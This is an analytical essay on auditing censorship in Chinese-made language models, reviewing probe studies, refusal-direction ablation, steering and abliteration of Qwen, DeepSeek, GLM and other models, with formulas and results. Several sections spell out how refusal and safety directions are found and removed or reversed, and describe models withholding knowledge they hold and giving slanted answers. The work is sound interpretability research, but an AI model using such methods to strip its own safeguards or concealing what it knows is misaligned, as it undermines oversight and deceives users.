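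The hardest problem is telling whether a model lacks information or withholds it. The summary of CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (October 2026) described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Qwen's answers alone cannot establish that, because a model trained to withhold the information could give the same answers.

The picture study ran into this difficulty on a large scale. About 85 percent of answers left out or misstated facts that Yang and colleagues had expected, and the models from outside China did slightly worse than the Chinese ones. Most of these failures were ordinary omissions. For 52 subjects, the researchers tried both a picture and a written name. The models slanted 36.5 percent of their answers when given the name, but only 9.8 percent when given the picture. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether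 the pictures kept the models closer to the facts or the models often failed to recognise what the pictures showed.

An auditor can sometimes tell from the answers that a model knows what it refuses to say. GLM-Z1 described in English what it refused to discuss in Chinese. Rager and colleagues got an R1 model to describe the Tiananmen protests by starting its reasoning with the words "I know that". But a model pushed to continue from those words may also invent an event, and an auditor who does not already know the facts cannot recognise the invention. If the model still gives nothing useful, the auditor cannot tell whether the facts are missing from the weights or a different prompt would have drawn them out.

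## Whether a model recognises a forbidden subject

A model's activations can show whether it recognised a subject as sensitive, which a refusal or evasive answer does not. If the activations for a question about Tiananmen differ consistently from those for an ordinary question, the model has registered something about the subject, whatever it then writes. Researchers usually look for this difference with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Probes identified politically sensitive prompts in every model that Frank tested, including an American one, so recognition alone is not evidence of censorship.

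### How a linear probe works

Frank probed nine open-weight models with 48 prompts. Half of them concerned six subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Party itself, Hong Kong, and COVID-19. The other half were controls, each matched to a sensitive prompt but about something unrelated to the Party. The procedure for one layer of one model has four steps:

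1. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at the last token, which can reflect the whole question.
2. Label each sensitive prompt 1 and each control 0.
3. Find a set of weights, one for each number in the activation, such that multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding up the products gives a score close to the label.
4. Classify a prompt as sensitive if its score is above one half, and count the correct classifications.

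Frank used a ridge classifier, which calculates the weights in a single step:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X is a table with one row per prompt and one column per number in the activation, so for Qwen3-8B it has 48 rows and 4,096 columns. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and y is the list of 48 labels. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The result, w, is the list of 4,096 weights.

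These weights minimise the sum of the squared errors on the labels plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The second term penalises large weights, and Frank set λ to 1. Without this penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the labels equally well, because there are far more weights than prompts. The list w is also a direction in activation space, like the difference between the two groups' average activations, but the classifier chooses it specifically to separate the groups.

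### Why perfect accuracy can mean nothing

The probe classified all 48 prompts correctly at every layer Frank tried, in all nine models. In Qwen3-8B it was just as accurate at telling food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, so a perfect score does not show that a model was trained to censor a subject. When Frank randomly shuffled the "sensitive" and "control" labels, the probe still scored 100 percent from the third layer onwards.

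The explanation is geometric. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, provided the points do not lie in a row. But no straight line can divide the four corners of a square so that each group contains two opposite corners. Each further dimension allows one more point, so a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can divide up to 4,097 points into any two groups, barring unlucky alignments. Such a boundary therefore exists for practically every one of the about 281 trillion ways to sort 48 prompts into two groups.

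Researchers who study how models represent grammar had met the same problem years earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so the probe had to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

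selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random one

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's part-of-speech score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network did nearly as well on random tags.

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this measure. It tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.5 percent on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This probe had the worst selectivity in the comparison, although other tests ranked it as the least prone to learning the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe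 can account for success on random tags. An activation records which word it belongs to, so a probe can read the word and look up its tag. The dispute does not affect Frank's first result, where accuracy was 100 percent on both real and shuffled labels and selectivity was therefore zero.

### Holding out a topic

A better test is to score the probe on prompts that were not used to fit it. With shuffled labels, accuracy on such prompts fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. Frank made the test harder by fitting the probe on five topics and scoring it on a sixth, so that a probe that had learned only to spot the word "Tiananmen" would fail on prompts about Tibet. Frank repeated this for each of the six topics and averaged the results.

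| Model | Developer | Average accuracy on the unseen topic | Hardest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 100% | none |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 100% | none |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Zhipu | 100% | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 99.0% | Tiananmen, 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 97.9% | Xinjiang, 88% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 94.8% | Tiananmen, 81% |
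| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 93.8% | Xinjiang, 75% |

The test groups were very small. Frank gives their size as 2 to 8 prompts, but those sizes add up to only 24 of the 48 prompts, and no group of 8 can yield a score of 94 percent. Groups of 4 to 16 would fit both the total and the published scores. If so, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B each missed one prompt, and the two lowest models missed three or four. Guessing would almost never get 44 out of 48 right, so the models clearly encode something that the topics share. But the differences between models are too small to interpret. Frank suggests that training GLM-Z1 to reason sharpened its recognition compared with GLM-4, but the evidence for this is only four prompts.

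The table also reports only each model's highest-scoring layer, which Frank picked from about twelve after seeing the results. As a check, Frank averaged the scores over a band of layers set in advance, from 40 to 75 percent of the way through the model. For six of the eight models, the average was within 6 points of the best layer's score. For GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini, it was 78.8 and 83.3 percent, each 16 points below the best layer's score.

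The probe may have learned only to recognise the topic of China, rather than political sensitivity. In Qwen3-8B it was perfect on Tiananmen and COVID-19 by the third layer, early enough to suggest that it relied on particular words. Its score on Tibet rose later, from 62.5 percent at layers 6 to 9 to 87.5 percent at layer 12.

Probes for harmful requests have failed by detecting wording rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that told harmful requests from harmless ones with over 98 percent accuracy, but a program that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95 percent on the same data. The probes did much worse on new datasets, where the accuracy of one for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 99.4 percent to 2.5 percent. The researchers also replaced the dangerous part of each request with something innocent,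 such as changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make one. The probes classified most of these innocent requests as harmful, and their accuracy recovered only when the researchers reworded the requests. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) likewise found that a classifier using only the words of a text did very well at detecting toxic language and attempts to break a model's rules.

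An auditor can guard against this by training a word-counting classifier on the same five topics and testing it on the sixth. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing. Harmless questions about China would also make better controls than Frank's unrelated topics and shuffled labels, which do not address the problem. There is some evidence, however, that Qwen3-8B registers more than keywords. A follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), found that the same keyword produced different scores at layer 16 depending on how the prompt framed it.

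### Recognition without censorship

Frank uses Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, to show that a model can recognise a sensitive subject without acting on it. Yi refused none of the political questions in English and 6.2 percent in Chinese, although probes separated the sensitive prompts from the controls with high accuracy. Frank concludes that Yi's post-training never taught it to act on what it recognised.

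Yi is a weaker example than it seems. Frank left it out of the main results because of problems with the data and gives no score for unseen topics, so shuffled labels may achieve similarly high accuracy. Yi's low refusal rate does not show that it was uncensored, because Qwen2.5-7B refused just as rarely in Chinese and almost all its answers were slanted.

Phi-4-mini, an American model, is a better example. It has the same probe score on unseen topics as Qwen2.5-7B, yet it seldom gave the official line in Frank's Chinese-language test. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the lowest probe score of the eight models but gave the official line in most of its answers. An auditor could not have guessed from the probe scores alone which models were slanted.

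We should expect a capable model to recognise these subjects. A model trained on a wide range of text about China will have learned to associate Tiananmen and Xinjiang with repression, protest and censorship, and it needs those associations to answer questions about these subjects accurately.

GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini score lowest in the middle layers, though still well above chance. They are also the two models whose Chinese answers the judge model rated least slanted. If the two measures were unrelated, the same two models would come last on both about one time in 28. Frank found a similar split by recalculating the political direction from random resamples of the prompts. In Qwen3-8B, resampling barely changed the direction from layer 12 onwards, with a cosine above 0.95 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In the GLM-4 and Phi models, the cosine was between 0.55 and 0.83.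 Frank takes this as a sign that censorship training produces a sharper direction. But nobody had predicted either pattern, four of the eight models come from one family, and a direction that separates the prompts less well would be less stable whatever the reason for the weaker separation.

### When a probe finds nothing

An audit that finds no sign of recognition doesn't prove the model lacks it, because the method may have missed it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for party politics in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, a trained probe had an AUC of 0.945, which means that it would score a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. Using the direction between the two groups' average activations at the same layer gave an AUC of only 0.715, where 0.5 is chance. In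 the first five layers, even the trained probe scored between 0.53 and 0.70. An auditor who used the simpler method, or tested only the early layers, could have missed most of the signal.

Methods can also work on one company's model and fail on another's. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) scored groups of prompts by how far a measurement of the model's activations differed from its usual values on harmless prompts. For a Qwen2.5 model, prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects stood out by 4.3 and 5.0 standard deviations on the paper's two measures. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 1.8 and 0.9, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise. Yet tests of DeepSeek models' answers have repeatedly found censorship. A negative result is therefore meaningful only if the same procedure works on a comparable model that is known to censor.

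Some censorship may also involve no recognition. If a developer removed every mention of an event from the training text to comply with the Chinese standard, the model could not recognise the event. A model trained mostly on the official account could likewise repeat that account as it would any other fact, without recognising the subject as sensitive.

### Four levels of evidence

Frank sorts claims that a model "encodes" a concept into four levels, and argues that most published probe studies stop at the first:

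1. **Separation.** A probe distinguishes the prompts it was fitted to. With few prompts and thousands of dimensions this is nearly automatic.
2. **Generalisation.** A probe fitted to some topics correctly classifies a topic it has not seen, so it has found something the topics share.
3. **Causal effect.** Removing the direction from the computation changes the model's behaviour, so the model uses it or something closely tied to it.
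4. **Manner of failure.** The model's behaviour after the removal indicates what else the direction carried. Qwen3-8B started naming the wrong historical events, for example, while three other models mostly gave accurate or partly accurate answers.

By this standard, Yi is at the first level, eight models reach the second, and the four whose directions Frank ablated reach the third and fourth. The scale is useful, but each level needs its own controls. Wang's results show that a probe can pass a test on unseen prompts by relying on their wording. A large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will alter a model's answers, so evidence at the third level is weak unless changes of the same size in unrelated directions have less effect.

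Other researchers have used far more data to probe models for ideology, mostly in American politics. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write a statement by each of 552 US lawmakers. They fitted a separate ridge probe to every attention head, one of the units in a layer's attention part. The probes predicted each lawmaker's left-right position, as calculated from their votes. For lawmakers left out of the fitting, the best probes' rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 with the vote-based ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

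With shuffled labels, the correlation was around 0.15. Picking the best of Llama-2's 1,024 heads would produce roughly that much by chance. The same selection effect applies, on a smaller scale, to Frank's choice of the best layer.

The probes of Kim and colleagues, trained only on politicians, also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. That is strong evidence at the second level. The researchers then pushed the activations along the probes' directions while the models wrote essays on nine issues. The essays shifted left or right as predicted, so the study also provides evidence at the third level.

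Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied the method to 695 members of the European Parliament and found correlations of 0.42 to 0.67. The study has no causal test, so it stops at the second level. Its most useful result for an auditor comes from a control task that had nothing to do with politics, in which the models spelled American politicians' names backwards. The best probes still recovered the politicians' ideology, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, so the models evidently represented ideology even when the task didn't require it. A probe that detects Tiananmen in a model's activations may likewise be detecting an association that the model isn't using.

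Other studies reach the third level, with some limits. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, changed the models' political leaning by altering attention heads. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that an ideology direction carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating how people vote, which suggests that a model has several partly separate representations of ideology. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) probes several axes because a single left-right axis can mix up different concepts. A single "sensitive to the Party" direction could have the same fault, since it groups a pandemic with a massacre and a head of state.

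Tam's work on Llama reaches the third level and offers some evidence at the fourth. Pushing activations along the partisan direction reversed the model's position on some policies and led it to invent quotations from real politicians on the matching side. Removing the direction made a sentence about Bernie Sanders neutral, but one about public health insurance still came out conservative. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore it.

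A probe's label can also mislead. In *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), the same model completed 84 sentences with balanced text, but nearly all its scores fell on the Republican side, so an auditor who trusted them would have called the model right-wing. Most of the offset was a constant that came from the collection of tweets. Much of the rest came from a feature that responds to numbered lists and formal citations, which were more common in the Republican tweets.

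Tam also compared this model with the version from before Meta post-trained it. Pushing the earlier version along a single feature for anti-Biden rhetoric or progressive advocacy made it write partisan text, while the post-trained version stayed balanced under the same test. Tam concludes that post-training left the political features in place but cut their link to the answers. The link cannot be fully cut, because pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction did change what it wrote.

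## Directions that turn refusal on and off

A probe can show that a model's activations distinguish a question about Tiananmen from an ordinary one, but not that this difference causes a refusal. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model answers and see whether the answer changes. In several Qwen models, these changes have sharply reduced refusals on political questions, but the new answers were often unreliable, and some still gave the official line.

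### Removing a signal or reversing it

Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one group's average activation from another's. They then divide the result by its length, so that the direction v has a length of one:

v = (average of group A − average of group B) / length of the difference

Frank found a direction for a prompt's subject by comparing prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party with prompts on unrelated subjects. Other researchers compare prompts the model refuses with prompts it answers, which gives a direction for refusal itself.

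Ablation takes the direction out of an activation h:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Here h·v is the component of h along v, and α sets how much of it to subtract. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With α = 1, the new activation is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. With α = 8, the new activation is (2 − 9.6, 1 − 12.8) = (−7.6, −11.8). Its component along v is −14, which is seven times the original size and has the opposite sign.

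Ablation multiplies the activation's component along v by 1 − α, so only α = 1 removes it exactly. Setting α = 2 reverses the component's sign without changing its size, and larger values push the model further in the opposite direction. This is close to activation steering, in which the researcher adds a positive or negative multiple of v to the activation.

On Qwen3-8B, Frank tried α values of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 at 12 layers, but not 1. Most refusals persisted at 2, and none remained at 8, where the political signal was seven times as strong as before and pointed the opposite way. At 20, the text became less coherent. A value somewhat above 1 might be justified if later layers restore part of what the ablation removes. But after a change as large as the one at 8, the model may stop refusing because it no longer represents the question as being about Tiananmen, and the sweep cannot rule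 that out.

Frank also ran sweeps on three other models, but lists the α values only for Qwen3-8B and does not state which value was used to compare the models.

### What Frank's ablations changed

That comparison covered GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. A human reader sorted 96 of the models' answers to political questions, 32 from each of three conditions. Frank removed the political direction in one condition, and in another removed a safety direction calculated from harmful and harmless requests.

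| Type of answer | No ablation | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Made-up content | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Frank concludes that these models answer correctly once the political direction is removed, but accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17. Chance alone would split those 32 accurate answers at least this unevenly about 80 percent of the time. With partly factual answers included, the total rose from 20 to 24, but removing the safety direction instead gave 25. The four categories also account for 31 of the 32 answers without ablation, so there was at most one refusal to remove.

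Qwen3-8B responded differently to ablation. It wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's short-lived invitation to criticise the Party. Frank reports in the text that 72 percent of answers had a wrong event or a wrong date, but the table lists 39 percent with wrong events and 20 percent with wrong dates, a total of 59. The total comes close to 72 only if it includes the 14 percent of answers that lost the topic altogether. Another 19 percent were incoherent, and 1 percent were accurate.

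Frank attributes this to how Qwen3-8B is built, with its knowledge of Tiananmen and its tendency to censor the subject lying along the same direction. A simpler explanation is that steering pushed the model away from the topic itself. The direction separates sensitive Chinese subjects from unrelated ones, so it must partly represent the topic, and every α in the sweep reversed it. We should expect a model pushed hard away from Tiananmen to write about something else. The other three models may have kept to the right events because they store knowledge differently, or because Frank pushed them less.

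As a control, Frank removed a sentiment direction, a formality direction and a random direction, all unrelated to politics. In Qwen3-8B, which refused about 17 of 72 questions, this never changed the number of refusals by more than two. That supports Frank's claim that the political direction in particular matters. The controls provide weaker support in models that seldom refuse. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only two of 48 questions, and removing a control direction changed that count by two. Phi-4-mini refused three, and removing the sentiment direction at one layer raised the count to seven.

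Even in Qwen3-8B, the result depended on the prompts used to derive the direction. A direction derived from Tiananmen prompts reduced refusals on Tiananmen from about 100 percent to zero. A direction derived from prompts on eight subjects reduced refusals on the wider set of questions only from 23.6 percent to roughly 18.4 percent, a difference of three or four questions out of 72, compared with two for a control direction.

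Frank had also used four of the eight Tiananmen prompts to choose α, so Frank repeated the test on ten separate prompts and reports that ablation eliminated refusal at every layer. But Qwen3-8B had refused none of those ten prompts before ablation, and at two of the six layers it refused one of them afterwards.

Frank's follow-up study provides better evidence of cause, though again for only one subject. Frank added or subtracted varying amounts of the political direction while Qwen3-8B answered 120 political prompts in 15 categories. On the eight Tiananmen prompts, the refusal rate fell steadily from 100 percent to zero as the steering grew stronger. This gradual change is harder to attribute to chance than a single before-and-after difference. Three judge models labelled the answers, and a check by human readers suggests that about 97 percent of their refusal labels for Qwen were right.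 However, Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120 prompts without steering, and eight of those concerned Tiananmen, so the study provides very little evidence about why the model refuses anything else.

### Blank reasoning in models distilled from R1

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, derived directions from a model's behavior rather than from the subject of the question. They sampled the first 15 tokens of several replies to each prompt, searched them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "Certainly", and used the matches to score the prompt from −1 (full compliance) to 1 (full refusal). Their refusal–compliance vector is the average activation for refused prompts minus the average for answered prompts, with clear cases given more weight. They built and tested it on harmful and harmless requests, so it is not in itself evidence about political censorship.

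Cyberey and Evans derived a separate vector from blank reasoning, which several teams have seen in DeepSeek's R1. They studied three smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them on its output, and gave them 1,455 prompts on subjects that the Communist Party would probably find objectionable.

| Size of model | Refused | Left reasoning blank | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
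| 7 billion parameters | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

On 500 harmless prompts, no model refused more than 2 percent or left its reasoning blank on more than 3 percent. The political prompts came from collections meant to provoke censorship, so everyday political questions would probably produce lower rates.

Nearly every political refusal had blank reasoning, but 33 to 44 percent of the replies had blank reasoning without refusing. These replies often gave the official line and were most common on Taiwan and Tibet. Outright refusals were most common on Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests.

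One of these models begins its reasoning section with either a single line break, after which it reasons, or a double line break, after which it closes the section immediately. Cyberey and Evans subtracted the probability of the single break from that of the double break and weighted the activations by this score to get what they call a "thought suppression" vector. They didn't need a list of stock phrases or a judge model to compute the score, because it comes directly from the model's probabilities.

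Their steering formula also separates removal from reversal, which Frank's sweep did not:

h′ = h − (component of h along v) + λv*

They measure the component from the average activation of borderline prompts, and v* is the direction v scaled to match full suppression. Setting λ to 0 removes the signal without pushing the model the other way. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this left the two kinds of line break about equally likely. Making the model reason reliably took a negative λ, while a positive λ made it likely to skip its reasoning.

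When asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989, this model normally left its reasoning blank and apologised. With the vector strongly reversed, it described pro-democracy protests led by students and workers, which the government put down with tanks, causing deaths. The model therefore contained some information about the event. However, its account was inaccurate and incomplete, because it dated the start of the protests to 4 June instead of April and mentioned tear gas and rubber bullets but not live gunfire.

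Cyberey and Evans also report that stronger steering led the model to recognise Taiwan as an independent nation. However, the prompt asked for persuasive arguments that Taiwan should break away from China, so the model may simply have started following the prompt. Its reasoning also included the false claim that Taiwan won international recognition as an independent nation in 1971, the year the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing.

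In another example, the prompt was a request for code words that would let people mock Xi Jinping without alerting censors. The steered model wrote out its reasoning and then refused, so blank reasoning and refusal seem to have partly separate causes. But these are single examples, and Cyberey and Evans did not count how often steering changed the final answers to political questions.

### Measuring refusals before and after steering

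In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) of the company Multiverse Computing report refusal rates for three Qwen3-Next models. They found that searching for stock phrases missed many of these models' refusals, so they had a judge model score five answers to each prompt. They told the judge to define refusal broadly, including denying well-documented events, feigning ignorance and praising the government instead of answering, so their refusal rates include many slanted answers.

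They compared plain subtraction of averages with a version that takes account of how much activations normally vary:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (average of refused prompts − average of answered prompts)

The table Σ shows how much the activations of answered prompts vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the two averages differ by 4 along one axis, where the answered prompts have a variance of 8, and by 2 along another, where the variance is 1. Subtracting the averages gives (4, 2), which points mostly along the first axis. Dividing these differences by the variances gives (0.5, 2), which points mostly along the second axis because a difference of 2 is large compared with the usual variation there. García-Ferrero and colleagues also tried weighting the prompts by their refusal scores, as Cyberey and Evans had done.

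They then subtracted a small multiple of the vector at several layers for every token of the answer. The table gives the weighted version's results on 340 prompts about Chinese politics and on two tests of other abilities.

| Model | Refusals, before and after | Coding score, before and after | Engineering score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 92.4% → 23.8% | 95.7% → 93.9% | 76.9% → 67.7% |
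| Qwen3-Next-4B-Thinking | 81.5% → 34.7% | 87.2% → 86.6% | 66.8% → 66.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-4B-Instruct | 89.1% → 32.6% | 73.8% → 73.2% | 61.6% → 61.2% |

The largest model lost 9 points on engineering questions and about 3 on philosophy, but its scores for school mathematics, health questions and following instructions hardly changed. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not aim for zero refusals, because some of the political prompts ask for help with insurrection. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same size. Still, a vector that only disrupted the model would probably have damaged its mathematics and coding too, so these results are much stronger causal evidence than Frank's three-model comparison.

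Refusal rates depended heavily on the choice of comparison prompts. With plain subtraction, the 80-billion-parameter model still refused 33 percent of the test prompts when the vector came only from prompts about China. Adding more political prompts, along with mathematics, code and general conversation, raised this to 59 percent. With the weighted version, the same additions lowered refusals from 47 to 24 percent. A direction that controls refusal may therefore exist even if an auditor's first vector fails to reduce refusals. Many of the added political prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the 24 percent result does not show that the vector would work on unfamiliar subjects.

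García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were true. Their example of a steered answer, a detailed timeline of the 1989 protests, gives correct dates for the death of the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, the newspaper editorial condemning the "turmoil" and the declaration of martial law. It also lists Chen Ziming among the victims of the shooting, but he went to prison and lived until 2014. Such errors matter to anyone who uses refusal removal or steering to draw out what Chinese models withhold, as *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does.

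The team also added the vector instead of subtracting it and tested the effect on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service was collapsing and whether the European Union would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen. The 80-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on these questions rose from 25 percent to as much as 72 percent, but it rose only modestly on general prompts. A vector based largely on refusals about China can thus make a model refuse questions about Britain. Because the vector controls a broader tendency to refuse, its effect on Chinese subjects does not show that a Chinese rule created it.

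García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the vector's size was spread over many of its coordinates, and took this as evidence against refusal depending on a single direction. But a single direction can have many non-zero coordinates; the vector (0.6, 0.8), for example, has two. To show that refusal needs several directions, they would have to remove one and find that others still produced refusals.

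### Political and safety refusals

If political refusals use the same internal mechanism as refusals of dangerous requests, an auditor will find it harder to tell censorship from safety training. Frank measured the cosine between the political direction and the safety direction. The two were nearly perpendicular (cosine near zero) in Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B. In GLM-4-9B they were nearly aligned in the early layers (0.93) but nearly perpendicular in the late ones (about zero).

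The GLM-4 result depended on the choice of political prompts. With a broader set, the cosine at layer 6 dropped from 0.93 to 0.16, and the margin of error included zero. The number of prompts also mattered. For Yi, an early estimate from eight pairs of safety prompts gave a cosine of 0.83, but 120 pairs gave 0.06. Frank now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for the safety direction, yet calculated the political direction from only 24.

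A cosine near zero does not show that the refusals themselves are separate. Frank's directions distinguish kinds of content, separating sensitive subjects from unrelated ones and harmful requests from harmless ones. A model could represent Tiananmen and bomb-making differently and still use the same later step to refuse both. Frank reports that removing the safety direction also removed political censorship from Qwen3-8B, which would be consistent with a shared step. However, the reader still classed 35 percent of those answers as refusals and 23 percent as evasive.

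Frank also tested whether one model's political direction works in another. The directions from Qwen3-8B and GLM-4 had a cosine of 0.004, and using Qwen's direction on GLM-4 reduced its refusals only from five in 48 to four. Frank could not run the same test with DeepSeek or Phi because their activations contain a different number of values. The failure is weak evidence for Frank's conclusion that each company's models handle censorship in their own way, because models trained separately have no reason to use the same coordinates. Two models could censor in the same way and still have unrelated directions until someone worked out how to translate between them. In practice, an auditor needs to find a new direction for each model.

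### What remains when the refusals are gone

Hobbyists edit the weights of open-weight models to permanently remove a refusal direction, then publish the edited versions. They call the edit abliteration, and usually find the direction using harmful and harmless requests, not political ones. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, with their abliterated versions. Ko is a university teacher and a member of Taiwan's parliament, and so has a political stake in how models describe Taiwan.

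The original Qwen refused in 23 of 27 responses about the events of 1989 and gave the official account in the other four. The abliterated version never refused. This is better evidence than Frank's cosines that political and safety refusals share a cause, at least in this model. But the abliterated version also stored many of the altered weights at higher precision, and Ko did not verify how its makers had calculated them. Rager and colleagues found that rounding alone could bring refusals back in a version of R1, so the change in precision might have contributed to the drop in refusals.

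Ko also gave the models pairs of opposing statements and measured how likely they were to answer yes to each. When the statements were in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, the original Qwen had a 57 percent probability of answering yes to the claim that the army fired on civilians in 1989, and a 58 percent probability of answering yes to its denial. After abliteration, the probability was 63 percentage points higher for the claim than for the denial, so the edit changed more than refusals.

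The abliterated Qwen still mostly gave the official position on Taiwan. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 77 percent in Traditional characters, 98 percent in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, and 80 percent in English. Phrases calling Taiwan an inalienable or integral part of China appeared in 115 of its 243 longer answers, down from 166. The model also used the government's term "political turmoil" as if it were an ordinary name for the 1989 protests.

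Ko tried to steer the slant directly, with little success. A direction taken from statements that name the state as the Republic of China (Taiwan) moved scores on new statements by only 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's. Four sentences in a system prompt raised the abliterated Qwen's score above 0.9, but those sentences contained much of what the test covered. Researchers have not yet found a direction that removes a slant as effectively as some directions remove refusals.

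Abliteration mostly made NVIDIA's Bolt, which had rarely refused anyway, more likely to say yes. The probability of a yes rose from 22 to 51 percent when the model was asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, and from 42 to 60 percent when it was asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. An auditor who asked only the first question would have thought that abliteration had uncovered a hidden opinion.

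Bolt also had its own slant. Before abliteration, its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 91 percent in Simplified characters, but only 6 percent in Traditional characters and 3 percent in English. Abliteration left this gap almost unchanged. Bolt may have learned the slant from its training text, since Ko found that passages about Taiwan in a collection of 740,000 Chinese web documents used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified characters as in Traditional ones. NVIDIA also lists output from Chinese models among its post-training data, and that output could have passed on a slant that a Chinese developer had trained into its model. Removing the refusal direction doesn't show which explanation is right.

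## How recognition leads to refusal inside the network

Steering alters the activation that every later part of the model receives, so it cannot show which parts turn a recognised subject into a refusal. Researchers look for those parts by changing one component at a time. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found a component that contributes almost nothing directly to a refusal but influences later components that contribute more. The measured effects are small, and Frank has not shown that removing this component makes Qwen answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

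### What an attention head does

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel. Qwen3-8B has 32 in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in all. For each token, a head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current token's activation. If a head at the end of "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" gives "Tiananmen" a weight of 0.9, nearly everything it adds comes from that word. Heads often specialise, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes them as the main way a transformer routes information.

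An auditor might want to find individual heads because a head can cause a refusal indirectly, by affecting later heads. Suppose one head adds a vector whenever the prompt mentions Tiananmen, and this vector has no direct effect on any word's score. A later head responds to the vector by making "I cannot" much more likely. Ranking the heads by their direct contribution to the refusal would find only the later one. But the early head links the subject to the refusal, and its attention weights could show the auditor which words triggered it.

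### Four tests on Qwen3-8B

In *How Alignment Routes*, published in April 2026 and later revised, Frank searched for such heads using 120 pairs of prompts on 15 subjects. Each pair matches a sensitive question with a control of similar form and seriousness about another country. For example, the control for the question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 is the same question about the Berlin Wall. These controls are better than the unrelated topics in Frank's probe study, but a head that responds only to China, and not to political sensitivity, would still distinguish the two groups.

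Frank began with each head's direct contribution to the output. The model scores a token by multiplying the final activation by a vector for that token, and the final activation is the sum of everything the components have added. Ignoring a rescaling step, a head's contribution is

(head's addition to the sensitive prompt)·d − (head's addition to the control)·d

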